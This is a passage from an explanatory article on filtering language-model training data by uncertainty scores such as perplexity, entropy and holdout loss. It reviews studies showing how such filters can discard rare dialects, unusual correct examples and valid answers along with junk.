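# What is lost when training data is filtered by a model's own uncertainty

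## What is filtering by a model's own uncertainty?

Filtering by a model's own uncertainty is a way of choosing training data. A machine-learning model processes each candidate example, and a formula turns the model's output into an uncertainty score, a number for how unsure or surprised the model is. A rule called an uncertainty filter then keeps or discards the example based on that score. Developers of large language models use these filters because the data they collect, mostly web text, contains a lot of junk, such as garbled encodings, stray menus, and long lists of search keywords. A language model gives a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of a word), and junk tends to be hard to predict. But so is a dialect that was rare in the model's training data, a fact that appears on a single page, or a proof that uses an unusual method. A filter that removes junk may remove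 these too, and the loss is easy to miss because nobody sees how the model would have turned out if it had been trained on the discarded text.

### A small model choosing for a larger one

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, describe a typical case. They split a large text collection at random into two parts and trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on one of them. The small model then scored every document in the other part by perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to that model. Set the filter to "low" and the share to keep at one half, and the more surprising half of the documents disappears. A model with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters then trains from scratch on what remains. The random split matters, since text that the small model had already trained on would look less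 surprising than it should. (They also tried keeping the middle or the top of the range, and those settings in fact served them best.)

The general procedure has few moving parts:

1. Choose a reference model, the model that computes the scores. It may be the model that is going to train, an earlier version of it, or a separate one.
2. Run every example through the reference model and compute one score for each.
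3. Set a cut, either a fixed threshold or a band of percentiles.
4. Keep the examples inside the cut and train on them.

The third step can use either a fixed threshold or a percentile band. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which built language models for Chinese law, dropped every document with a perplexity above 30 under an existing 4-billion-parameter model. A fixed threshold like this doesn't set how much data is kept, and a perplexity of 30 may not mean the same under two models that split text into tokens differently. A percentile band keeps a chosen fraction of the data, called the keep rate (Ankner and colleagues call it the selection rate). *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared keep rates of 10, 30, 50 and 70%, each time taking the bottom, the middle or the top of the ranking.

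### An early case: CCNet

The practice predates today's chatbots. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) wanted to rank pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without using much compute. For each of 48 languages, they used the fast KenLM library to train a 5-gram model on Wikipedia. A 5-gram model is a table of statistics, not a neural network, and it predicts each token from the four before it. They computed each page's perplexity and used it to split the pages in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Each language had its own thresholds because the spread of scores seemed to depend on how much Wikipedia text the model was trained on; the English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one.

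Journalism and other well-written prose ended up in the head. Keyword lists got high perplexities and went into the tail, as intended, but so did valid text whose vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's, such as blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues therefore deleted nothing based on the score and left that decision to the data's users. Others have been less cautious. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) lists half a dozen projects that use KenLM perplexity to screen out low-quality text, and *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) still discards documents above a KenLM perplexity threshold.

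The blog comments illustrate a selection effect, which is a systematic difference between the kept data and the original data caused by the selection rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are in a regional dialect, and a filter keeps 500 documents, 10 of them in the dialect. The filter keeps 50% of all documents but only 20% of those in the dialect, so the dialect's share of the data falls from 5% to 2%. Selection effects can also be desirable, as when a filter removes junk.

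Filtering also shrinks the data, so a model may have to repeat what remains to reach its planned number of training tokens. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), one filter kept the quarter of the documents with the lowest perplexity, and the models trained on that quarter repeatedly. Comparing them with models trained on the full dataset would mix the effect of choosing those documents with the effect of repeating them. A matched random baseline, which is a model trained on a random subset of the same size, controls for the repetition. Marion and colleagues included one to test whether selecting by their scores beat selecting at random.

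### The scores and how to compute them

For a text of n tokens, the per-example loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occur, and perplexity is its exponential:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is 1.39 (with natural logarithms, as in all the examples here) and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token is replaced with a rare surname that has a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 13.5. In a text of 400 tokens with the same average otherwise, that surname would raise the perplexity only from 4 to 4.06. High perplexity therefore tends to pick out texts that are unusual throughout, or short texts with even one rare token.

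For an example with a label, such as a photograph with the caption "cat", the loss is −log p(correct label). It is 0.36 if the model gives the right label a probability of 0.7, and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. A related score, EL2N, is the length of the difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the right label and 0 elsewhere. For predictions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the first label correct, EL2N is the square root of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.62. Marion and colleagues adapted EL2N to text by averaging it over tokens.

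Predictive entropy looks at how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, whichever of them is right:

entropy = −Σ p(answer) × log p(answer)

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three possible answers give an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The margin is a cruder measure, the top probability minus the second. A small margin, unlike a small entropy, means the model is unsure. The two measures can disagree about which prediction is more uncertain. A prediction of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 is more uncertain than the prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by margin (0.01 against 0.2) but less uncertain by entropy (0.86 against 1.03).

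Disagreement needs several models, usually copies that started training from different random settings. If each casts a vote, vote entropy applies the entropy formula to the vote shares: a split of four to one gives 0.50, a unanimous vote 0. A simpler count takes the fraction of pairs that differ, which for four to one is 4 pairs out of 10. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also review measures that compare whole probability distributions, among them the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence:

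pairwise divergence = (1/M²) × Σ Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(answer) × log [p(answer) / q(answer)]

Here M is the number of models, and the double sum runs over all ordered pairs of them. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.88. If both models give 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0. The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so its predictive entropy is 0.69 in both and does not distinguish them. A weakness of the divergence is that it can grow without limit when one model gives an answer almost no probability.

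A single language model can stand in for a committee if it answers the same question repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words. Self-consistency is the share of the samples that give the most common answer:

self-consistency = (count of the most common answer) / (number of samples)

If seven of ten sampled answers match, the agreement score is 0.7. For free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways, semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and applies the entropy formula to the groups. Groups of seven, two and one give an entropy of 0.80. Generating ten samples takes ten times as much computation as generating one, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a probe that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal states in a single pass.

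### What a score has to see

Loss, perplexity and EL2N compare the model's prediction with a label or the next token in the data, while entropy, margin, disagreement and self-consistency need only the input. This difference doesn't matter for raw text, where the next token is always available, but only the second group can be used for questions that have no reference answers.

The two groups also react differently to mistakes. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and "dog" 0.01, and the label is "dog". The entropy is low, 0.11, so a filter on entropy keeps the example. The loss is high, 4.6, so a filter on loss removes it. Removing it is right if the label is wrong. But if the animal is a dog of a breed that looks like a cat, the filter has removed an example that could have corrected the model. The loss can't distinguish these two cases because it is the same in both.

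### Whose uncertainty?

"A model's own uncertainty" is a loose term. In true self-scoring, the model that learns from the data also scores it, but most published experiments use a separate reference model. Marion and colleagues, for example, used reference models with 124 million to 52 billion parameters to filter data for models with 124 million or 1.5 billion. There is little alternative in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, because an untrained model can't produce useful scores. Computing time is another obstacle to self-scoring. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, found even perplexity filtering so slow that they replaced it with statistics on token frequency, which took less than a thousandth of the time and don't involve a model's uncertainty.

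*Institutional Books* (2026), a paper on a pipeline for cleaning scanned books, compared perplexities across one family of neural language models. Scores from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, closely predicted those from a model with 14 billion, so a small relative of the target model looks like a fair proxy, at least on this material. Scores from CCNet-style n-gram models agreed well with one another and helped to identify extreme cases, but they did not track the neural models' perplexity. A filter built on n-grams is therefore probably measuring something other than the target model's uncertainty.

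True self-scoring is easier once a model exists. *SynthCoder* (2025) comes close to this for code completion, scoring its fine-tuning data with the base model of the family it then trains. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) uses true self-scoring, with a model for matching images to captions that alternates between training and selecting its next training set.

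### Two neighbouring practices

Quality classifiers also score each document, but the score comes from a separate judgement of what good text is. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including FineWeb-Edu, which was trained on another model's ratings of educational value. Such a classifier can give a page a low score with high confidence. Developers also combine the two methods. Li and colleagues, for example, ran their legal web pages through the FineWeb-Edu scorer before applying their perplexity threshold. The methods can also overlap. A reference model trained only on Wikipedia gives low perplexity to text that resembles Wikipedia, so CCNet's score is in effect a judgement of style.

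The other related method is selective prediction, in which a finished model declines to answer when its uncertainty is high and may pass the question to a person. It may use the same uncertainty scores as a training filter. But a training filter changes what the model learns, whereas abstaining leaves the model unchanged and lets someone adjust the threshold later. Abstention works best with good calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 75 are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the result depends on the choice of bins.

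### Where in training the filters sit

Pretraining filters usually remove the most surprising text, on the theory that it contains the junk. Fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a model to a task, gives a reason to remove the least surprising text as well. SynthCoder discarded the 5% of its data with the highest perplexity as likely errors, and the 5% with the lowest as material the model already knew.

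The third setting is training on a model's own outputs, where self-consistency replaces perplexity as the measure of uncertainty. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model writes its own questions and answers. The method keeps a question only if the model reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and the student model does not already solve it. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) selects questions for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers. When there are no reference answers, it ranks the questions by uncertainty, has people label a small sample from across the ranking, and uses those labels to set the cut-offs.

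Without such labels, a filter based on agreement cannot separate consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) describes a filter that drops programming problems when a model's sampled solutions behave too differently from one another or all behave identically. Identical behaviour gives zero entropy whether the model has mastered the problem or makes the same mistake every time, so the filter removes problems the model always gets wrong in the same way along with those it always gets right.

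## What does an uncertainty score measure?

A high uncertainty score is as hard to interpret as a low one. Suppose a language model gives the recorded answer to a question a probability of 1/8, which makes the loss 2.08. The recorded answer may be wrong. The question may have eight good answers that share the probability equally. The answer may be correct but of a kind that was rare in the model's earlier training, or the whole topic may have been missing from that training. The loss is the same in all four cases, but only a wrong answer is a good reason to remove the example.

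| Cause of the high score | Example | Would more data of the same kind lower the score? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A photograph of a horse with the label "donkey" | No | Remove or relabel |
| Several right answers | "Name an animal that lives in the desert" | No | Keep, with the variety of answers |
| Rare but correct case | A horse in an unusual pose | Yes | Keep, perhaps with extra weight |
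| Unfamiliar topic | A manual for an obscure craft | Yes | Keep, and look for more |

### Open questions and vague questions

If a question has N equally good answers, a model that knows all of them gives each a probability of 1/N. Its loss on any one of them is log N, and further training can't lower it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how much this matters in practice, using 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. It applied 16 uncertainty scores to five language models and measured how well each score ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy got 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several answers. Averaged over the models, all 16 scores did worse on the questions with several answers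 than on the single-answer ones.

Vague questions caused the opposite error. A question like "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), doesn't specify the sport. The models mostly picked one reading and answered it confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A filter on these scores would therefore tend to drop good open questions and keep badly posed ones. Combining several scores doesn't seem to solve this. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combined scores still failed to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge, and that adding a classifier for ambiguity improved error prediction.

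### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Reducible uncertainty, also called epistemic, is uncertainty that more data would remove. Irreducible uncertainty, also called aleatoric, remains however much data there is, because the outcome varies or the label is wrong. The usual way to estimate the two uses a set of models and splits the entropy of their average prediction:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

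The average entropy represents the irreducible part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement represents the reducible part. In the earlier example, one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The total entropy is 0.69. Each model's own entropy is 0.33, and the remaining 0.37 is disagreement.

Even a perfect split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty would not determine which examples to remove, since open questions and wrong labels both produce irreducible uncertainty. Wrong labels teach a model errors, but many answers to an open question teach it to spread its probability over them, as it should.

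The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can also move. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that describing each example in more detail can make irreducible uncertainty reducible, because the extra detail may explain variation that looked random. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) notes that people often class disagreement between annotators as irreducible, but better guidelines will reduce it if unclear guidelines are the cause.

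*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same sort may never remove uncertainty that the formula classes as reducible. In Young's example, inputs are of two kinds, A and B, and the training data contains only A. A hidden switch determines the label of B but has no effect on A, so a model can learn the switch's setting from a single B example but not from any number of A examples. The paper is about collecting data, but the result is also relevant to filtering. If a filter drops a dataset's few B examples because they are surprising, no amount of the remaining kind of data can remove the model's uncertainty about B.

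### Rare images and mislabelled images

In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a score can tell rare examples from mislabelled ones when the experimenter knows which is which. They rebuilt the training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, so that each contained 20% noisy images with shuffled labels, 20% atypical images and 60% typical images. They defined atypical images in two ways. In the "frequency" version, each atypical image appeared once and each typical image twice. In the "C-score" version, the atypical images were the 20% of the dataset that fitted worst with the rest, according to an existing measure of consistency.

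The researchers then trained an image-recognition network for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and ranked the images by the probability the network gave to their labels in the dataset. In ordinary training, the atypical and noisy groups overlapped heavily near the bottom of the ranking, and the overlap grew until the two groups could not be distinguished by rank at the end of training. Dropping the lowest-ranked images would have removed both groups.

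Data augmentation, which here meant training the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, separated the atypical images from the noisy ones. A new crop of an oddly posed horse still shows a horse, so the network can learn more from it, but a new crop of a horse labelled "donkey" contradicts the other pictures as much as the original did. With standard augmentation, which alters every image, the atypical images rose in the ranking while the noisy ones stayed low, though the noisy ones rose gradually late in training, probably because the network was memorizing them. Targeted augmentation, which altered every image for three epochs and then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities at each epoch, kept the groups apart until the end of training.

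Test accuracy depended on the dataset:

| Training set | No augmentation | Standard | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, C-score | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100, C-score | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

Targeted augmentation separated the groups best on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it was the best of the three only on CIFAR-10. D'souza and colleagues suggest cleaning or relabelling noisy examples, and augmenting, reweighting or collecting more of the atypical ones. They did not test a filter based on this separation. In the frequency version, the atypical images were ordinary photographs that appeared half as often as the others, which is a mild form of rarity. A fact that appears once in a billion web pages is much rarer, and text has no alteration as safe as mirroring is for images.

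### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

With language models, the score may depend more on the topic than on the document. Before testing entropy as a filter on a model's own outputs, *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) measured it on 80 documents that the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written about 40 topics. The average entropy of the model's next-token predictions varied by up to 7 bits between topics and hardly at all within one. Seven bits is the difference between being certain of the next token and choosing among 128 equally likely ones. Mitchell attributes the variation to some topics appearing far more often than others in the model's training data.

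A single threshold on such a score mostly selects documents by topic. A garbled page about football could pass while a careful page about an obscure craft fails. Ranking documents within each topic would avoid that, but if the scores within a topic are nearly equal, the ranking carries little information. The evidence is narrow, since there were only two documents per topic, the model itself wrote all of them, and Mitchell inferred familiarity from the pattern of scores without measuring it.

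### Subtracting a second model's loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, try to isolate the reducible part with a second model. This model trains only on a holdout set, a sample of data kept apart from the main training set. Each candidate example then gets this score:

reducible holdout loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the holdout model

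To use invented numbers, an image that the main model has already learned might score 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A mislabelled image might score 4.6 − 4.5 = 0.1, because other data doesn't help a model predict a wrong label. A correctly labelled image that the holdout model has learned but the main model hasn't might score 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6. At each step the method draws a large random batch, computes the scores and trains on the highest-scoring tenth.

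Selecting training data by reducible holdout loss handles wrong labels well. When Mindermann and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a model trained this way reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for random order and 28% for always choosing the highest-loss images. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with unreliable labels, the method let one network reach 69% accuracy in 2 epochs instead of 30.

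The method needs labelled holdout data and a second model, which can be small and fairly inaccurate. The one used for Clothing-1M was trained on a tenth of the data and was right only 62% of the time. Without spare data, you can split the training set in half, train a model on each half and use each model to score the other half. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists the extra computation needed to train the second model, run it once over the whole training set and choose every batch.

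The method fails on rare examples. A holdout set from the same source contains few of them, so the holdout model also has a high loss on them. A correct but rare image might score 4.6 − 4.3 = 0.3, close to the mislabelled image's score. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) likewise describes both noisy examples and outliers getting low scores. Mindermann and colleagues want this behaviour, since a rare kind of example adds little to the average test loss. To check for it, they cut 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 to 6% of their images. Their method chose images from those classes somewhat less often than random selection did, whereas choosing by high loss picked them more often.

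"Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt" calls the holdout model's loss "irreducible", but this is the loss that remains after training on one particular holdout set, and a different set would give different scores. The paper's ethics statement leaves open whether the method would favour or neglect minority groups, and suggests an unbiased holdout set as a possible remedy.

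### Mapping examples during training

Another approach follows each example through training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability that a model gives to the dataset's label after each of E epochs, and compute two numbers:

confidence = (1/E) × Σ p(label at epoch e)

variability = √[(1/E) × Σ (p(label at epoch e) − confidence)²]

An example with a probability of 0.9 at every epoch has high confidence and no variability, and it counts as easy to learn. One that stays at 0.1 counts as hard to learn. An example with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.35, and it counts as ambiguous because its probability changes widely between epochs.

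Wrong labels tend to collect in the hard-to-learn region. The researchers took WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday situations, and flipped 1% of its labels, all on examples that had been easy to learn. After retraining, those examples had lower confidence. A simple classifier based on confidence then flagged 31 of about 40,000 original WinoGrande examples, and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones.

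That is useful for finding examples to check by hand, but a quarter to a third of what the classifier flagged was neither mislabelled nor ambiguous. Deleting the whole hard-to-learn region would be worse. A model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande got 77.9% on the dataset's validation questions, against 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for all the data. On a separate test set, it scored 87.2%, against 86.0% for the model trained on all the data. WinoGrande has unusually clean labels, so a noisier dataset might give a different result. Hard examples alone were not always enough, though. Models trained on the most ambiguous 17% or less of the data did no better than chance until the researchers replaced a tenth of that set with easy examples.

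Making a map takes labels and a full training run with several passes through the data, which rules out ordinary pretraining, where a model sees most text only once or a few times. Its regions also depend on how common each class is. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) used confidence to filter RuCoLA, a set of Russian sentences labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Of the 1,234 sentences the filter removed, 1,160 came from the smaller "unacceptable" class. The F1 score, averaged equally over the two classes, fell from 0.664 to 0.644. Removing the same number of sentences at random lowered it further, to 0.630, but each figure comes from one training run. Nobody checked how many of the removed labels were wrong, so the "unacceptable" class may have been badly labelled or just harder to learn.

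### Comparing small adapters

Training several complete language models to measure disagreement is expensive. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, use adapters instead, small sets of extra weights that train while the original model stays fixed. They attach five to GPT-2, a small and old language model, and train them for two epochs on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. For each pair they record the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example pushes an adapter's weights to change. The score is

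score = [(G₁ − G₂) / (G₁ + ε)] × [1 / (V₂ + ε)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the average gradient sizes in the first and second epochs, V₂ is the variance between adapters in the second, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient halves and the variance is 0.1, the score is about 5. With a variance of 0.5 it is about 1. The highest-scoring 5, 10 or 15% of the pairs go on to train a larger model.

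With other language models as judges, this selection matched or beat both random subsets and an established filter in 19 of 24 comparisons. Human judges preferred models trained on 10% of the data to models trained on all of it by 44 to 37 on one dataset and 49 to 43 on the other, with the rest ties. So a tenth of the data worked about as well as all of it, at least for general instructions.

It is less clear whether the score separates noise from missing knowledge. Yuan and colleagues interpret the variance between adapters as reducible uncertainty, yet their formula lowers an example's score when the variance is high. If they are right, the filter discards examples a model could still learn from. The variance may instead reflect noise, in which case their interpretation is wrong.

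Young gives a reason to doubt the interpretation. In one version of the two-input construction, the hidden switch makes the probability of a label on B either 0.9 or 0.1, and the true reducible uncertainty is 0.37, as in the example of the two disagreeing models. Young trained groups of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 because they all learned to predict 0.5, although the true reducible uncertainty was still 0.37. In a second, linear setting, the disagreement depended on the size of the random starting weights. These were toy problems, and Young measured disagreement between predictions, not gradients, so the size of the effect may not carry over to adapters. But five adapters on one fixed model share that model's gaps, and they may well agree on a topic that none of them has learned.

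Yuan and colleagues name two further weaknesses of the score. It depends on the size of a gradient but not its direction, so it may undervalue examples that matter for rare behaviours. It also relies on useful examples looking useful within the first two epochs, which may not happen with material that a model can learn only after learning something else.

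## How does removing confusing examples change what a model learns?

Training with log loss, the −log p of the earlier formulas, teaches a model the proportions of answers in its data. If 70% of the recorded answers to a question are A, the model's average loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.7. A filter that changes these proportions changes what the model learns to predict, even if every example it keeps is correct. A filter's effect on the proportions depends on whether its uncertainty score uses the answer or only the question.

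### How the probabilities shift

Call the input x (a question, say) and the outcome y (the recorded answer), and let p(y|x) be the share of each answer among the examples with that input. The filter keeps an example with probability w(x, y), which is always 1 or 0 under a fixed threshold. Of all the examples with input x, a fraction p(y|x) × w(x, y) both have the answer y and survive. Dividing this by the fraction that survive with any answer gives the answer's share of the kept data:

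p′(y|x) = p(y|x) × w(x, y) / Σ p(y′|x) × w(x, y′)

The sum runs over all possible answers y′.

If w depends on x alone, it is the same in every term and cancels out, so p′(y|x) equals p(y|x). Some questions become rarer, but the answers to each remaining question stay in the same proportions. Filters on entropy, margin or disagreement are of this kind because these scores don't use the recorded answer. Statistical work on selection often assumes this case. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), for instance, defines the problem as a shift in the inputs that leaves p(y|x) unchanged.

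Loss, perplexity and EL2N do use the outcome, so w doesn't cancel. *How to be fair?* (2024), a paper on biased datasets, proves a version of the result for two possible labels, in which selection multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their keep probabilities. If A outnumbers C by 7 to 1, and a filter keeps 90% of the A examples and 30% of the C examples, A outnumbers C by 21 to 1 in the kept data.

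### A question with three answers

Suppose a question has three recorded answers, with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the reference model has learned these shares exactly. The filter drops any example whose answer has a probability below a threshold. A new model then trains on the rest until it reproduces the proportions it sees:

| Filter | A | B | C | Entropy | New model's log loss on the original data |
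|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drop below 0.15 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.53 | Infinite |
| Drop below 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Infinite |

The loss becomes infinite because the model gives C a probability of zero, and −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. A real network never gives a probability of exactly zero. If it gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest between A and B as in the second row, its average loss on the original data is 1.17. It is also overconfident, since it gives A a probability of 78% when A occurs 70% of the time. If this new model then filtered the original data with a threshold of 0.25, it would also remove B.

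The filter has this effect whether or not C is a good answer. If C is a labelling error, the filter has repaired the data, and 78% and 22% are the right proportions. But if C is correct and just unusual, the model has learned to assign zero probability to a valid answer.

The result also depends on the reference model, because the filter can remove valid answers from the training data if the model gives them too little probability. For example, if it gives B a probability of 0.12, the 0.15 threshold removes B as well as C, although B is the answer a fifth of the time.

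An entropy filter, by contrast, treats every copy of this question the same way, because the entropy is 0.80 whichever answer appears. A filter with a cut at 0.6 removes every copy, while one that keeps a random half of such questions leaves the 70/20/10 split intact. Removing the question can still do harm, because the cancellation in the formula covers only inputs that remain in the data. For other inputs, the model must generalize from what is left. If all the open questions are gone, only questions with one dominant answer remain, and the model may well treat an open question as if it had one too.

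### Why document perplexity selects on outcomes

A perplexity filter selects documents by their outcomes, even though raw text has no labels. At every position in a document, a language model trains with the earlier tokens as the input and the next token as the outcome. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all those outcomes. When the filter drops a document, it removes hundreds of continuations because they were surprising on average.

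The formula applies at each position in a text, where w is the chance that the filter keeps a document that begins with the tokens so far and continues with a given next token. In the earlier dialect example, the filter kept 10 of 50 dialect documents (20%) and 490 of 950 others (about 52%). Suppose the next word is a standard word 95% of the time and a dialect word 5% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text shows whether the document is in dialect. After filtering, the dialect word's share falls to (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.52), or about 2%.

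If the opening sentences already make the dialect plain, the document is about equally likely to pass the filter with either continuation, so filtering hardly changes the odds between them. Instead, it makes the whole context rarer. A perplexity filter therefore reduces the amount of dialect in the training data and also makes the model less likely to predict dialect after a neutral context.

### Loss truncation: removing surprising outcomes on purpose

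Some researchers want the model to forget unlikely outcomes. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, argue that log loss gives bad examples too much influence. The loss has no upper limit, so a model is penalized heavily for giving any training text a probability near zero, even if the text is an error.

Their main test was writing headlines for news articles from a dataset called Gigaword. One article reports that Microsoft is releasing a new operating system, and the headline adds the word "Thursday", which isn't in the text given to the model. A model that learns to predict such words has to make up dates for other articles. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts absent from the article. These had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more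 than 80% needed new facts. (The losses appear to be totals for a whole headline, not averages per token.)

Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train on all the data with ordinary log loss for a while, a stage they call hotstarting, because an untrained model's losses carry no information.
2. From the losses of the last 10,000 examples, estimate the cut above which the highest fraction c lies.
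3. Continue training, but set the loss of every example above the cut to zero, so that it has no effect on the model.

The model being trained serves as its own reference model, and an excluded example returns to the training data if its loss later falls below the cutoff.

The theory behind the method replaces log loss with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance between the data's 70/20/10 split and the model's 78/22/0 split is 0.1. A judge shown one answer, equally likely to come from the data or the model, would guess its source wrong at least 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Losing C is therefore a small error by total variation distance, but log loss is infinite because the model gives C zero probability.

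A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the squared distance is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. That is no help when the divergence is infinite. Kang and Hashimoto prove a version for data with a fraction c removed:

(total variation distance)² ≤ ½ × KL(kept data ‖ model) + 2c + c²

In the three-answer example, c is 0.1. If the model matches the kept data exactly, the divergence is zero and the bound on the distance is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46, which is well above the true distance of 0.1. Once c passes about 0.41, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, because the distance can never be more than 1.

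In the headline experiment, c was 0.6, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. This value of c also means the method was ignoring 60% of the headlines at a time, when only about 35% needed outside facts. Even if it caught all of those, about two-fifths of the headlines it ignored needed no outside facts.

Kang and Hashimoto scored the model's headlines for quality, using human ratings, and for diversity, using a statistical comparison with real headlines. Both scales go up to 1. Truncation raised quality from 0.58 to 0.70 but lowered diversity almost as much, from 0.98 to 0.88. Their overall score, which combines the two, rose slightly from 0.55 to 0.58.

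Raters also judged how much of each headline the article supported. The truncated model scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines. But this version had an extra step that generated several headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth, and its diversity was only 0.12, so it is hard to attribute the factual gain to truncation alone.

Dropping a whole headline because of one unsupported word also discards the words that the source does support. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) instead excluded individual tokens from the training loss, so that a model could skip an unsupported word like "Thursday" and still learn from the rest of the headline. This made summaries more factual than ordinary training did, and the model didn't resort to copying the source.

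### What truncation costs

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models Under Total Variation Distance*, share the aim of giving unlikely text less weight, but object that dropping whole examples can wipe out particular kinds of text. They compared loss truncation with ordinary training on three tasks. It helped a little with translation and headlines, where the source text narrows down what a good output can be. On WritingPrompts, a collection of stories written in response to short prompts, it did harm:

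| Measure on WritingPrompts | Ordinary training | Loss truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Average story length, in tokens | 511 | 384 |
| Distinct four-word sequences | 84.3% | 76.5% |
| Similarity to human text (MAUVE, higher is better) | 56.4 | 45.4 |

Here c was only 0.1. Ji and colleagues attribute the shorter stories to the method dropping long examples with high losses. A loss summed over tokens grows with length, so a long story can exceed the cutoff even if none of its sentences is unusual. A filter that uses the average loss per token, as perplexity does, would avoid this bias. They also point out that the result depends on when hotstarting ends, because the model should be neither too random nor too certain at that point, and that there is no easy way to tell when it has reached that point.

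Their alternative keeps every example and multiplies the loss at each token by a weight:

weight = p / [γ + (1 − γ) × p]

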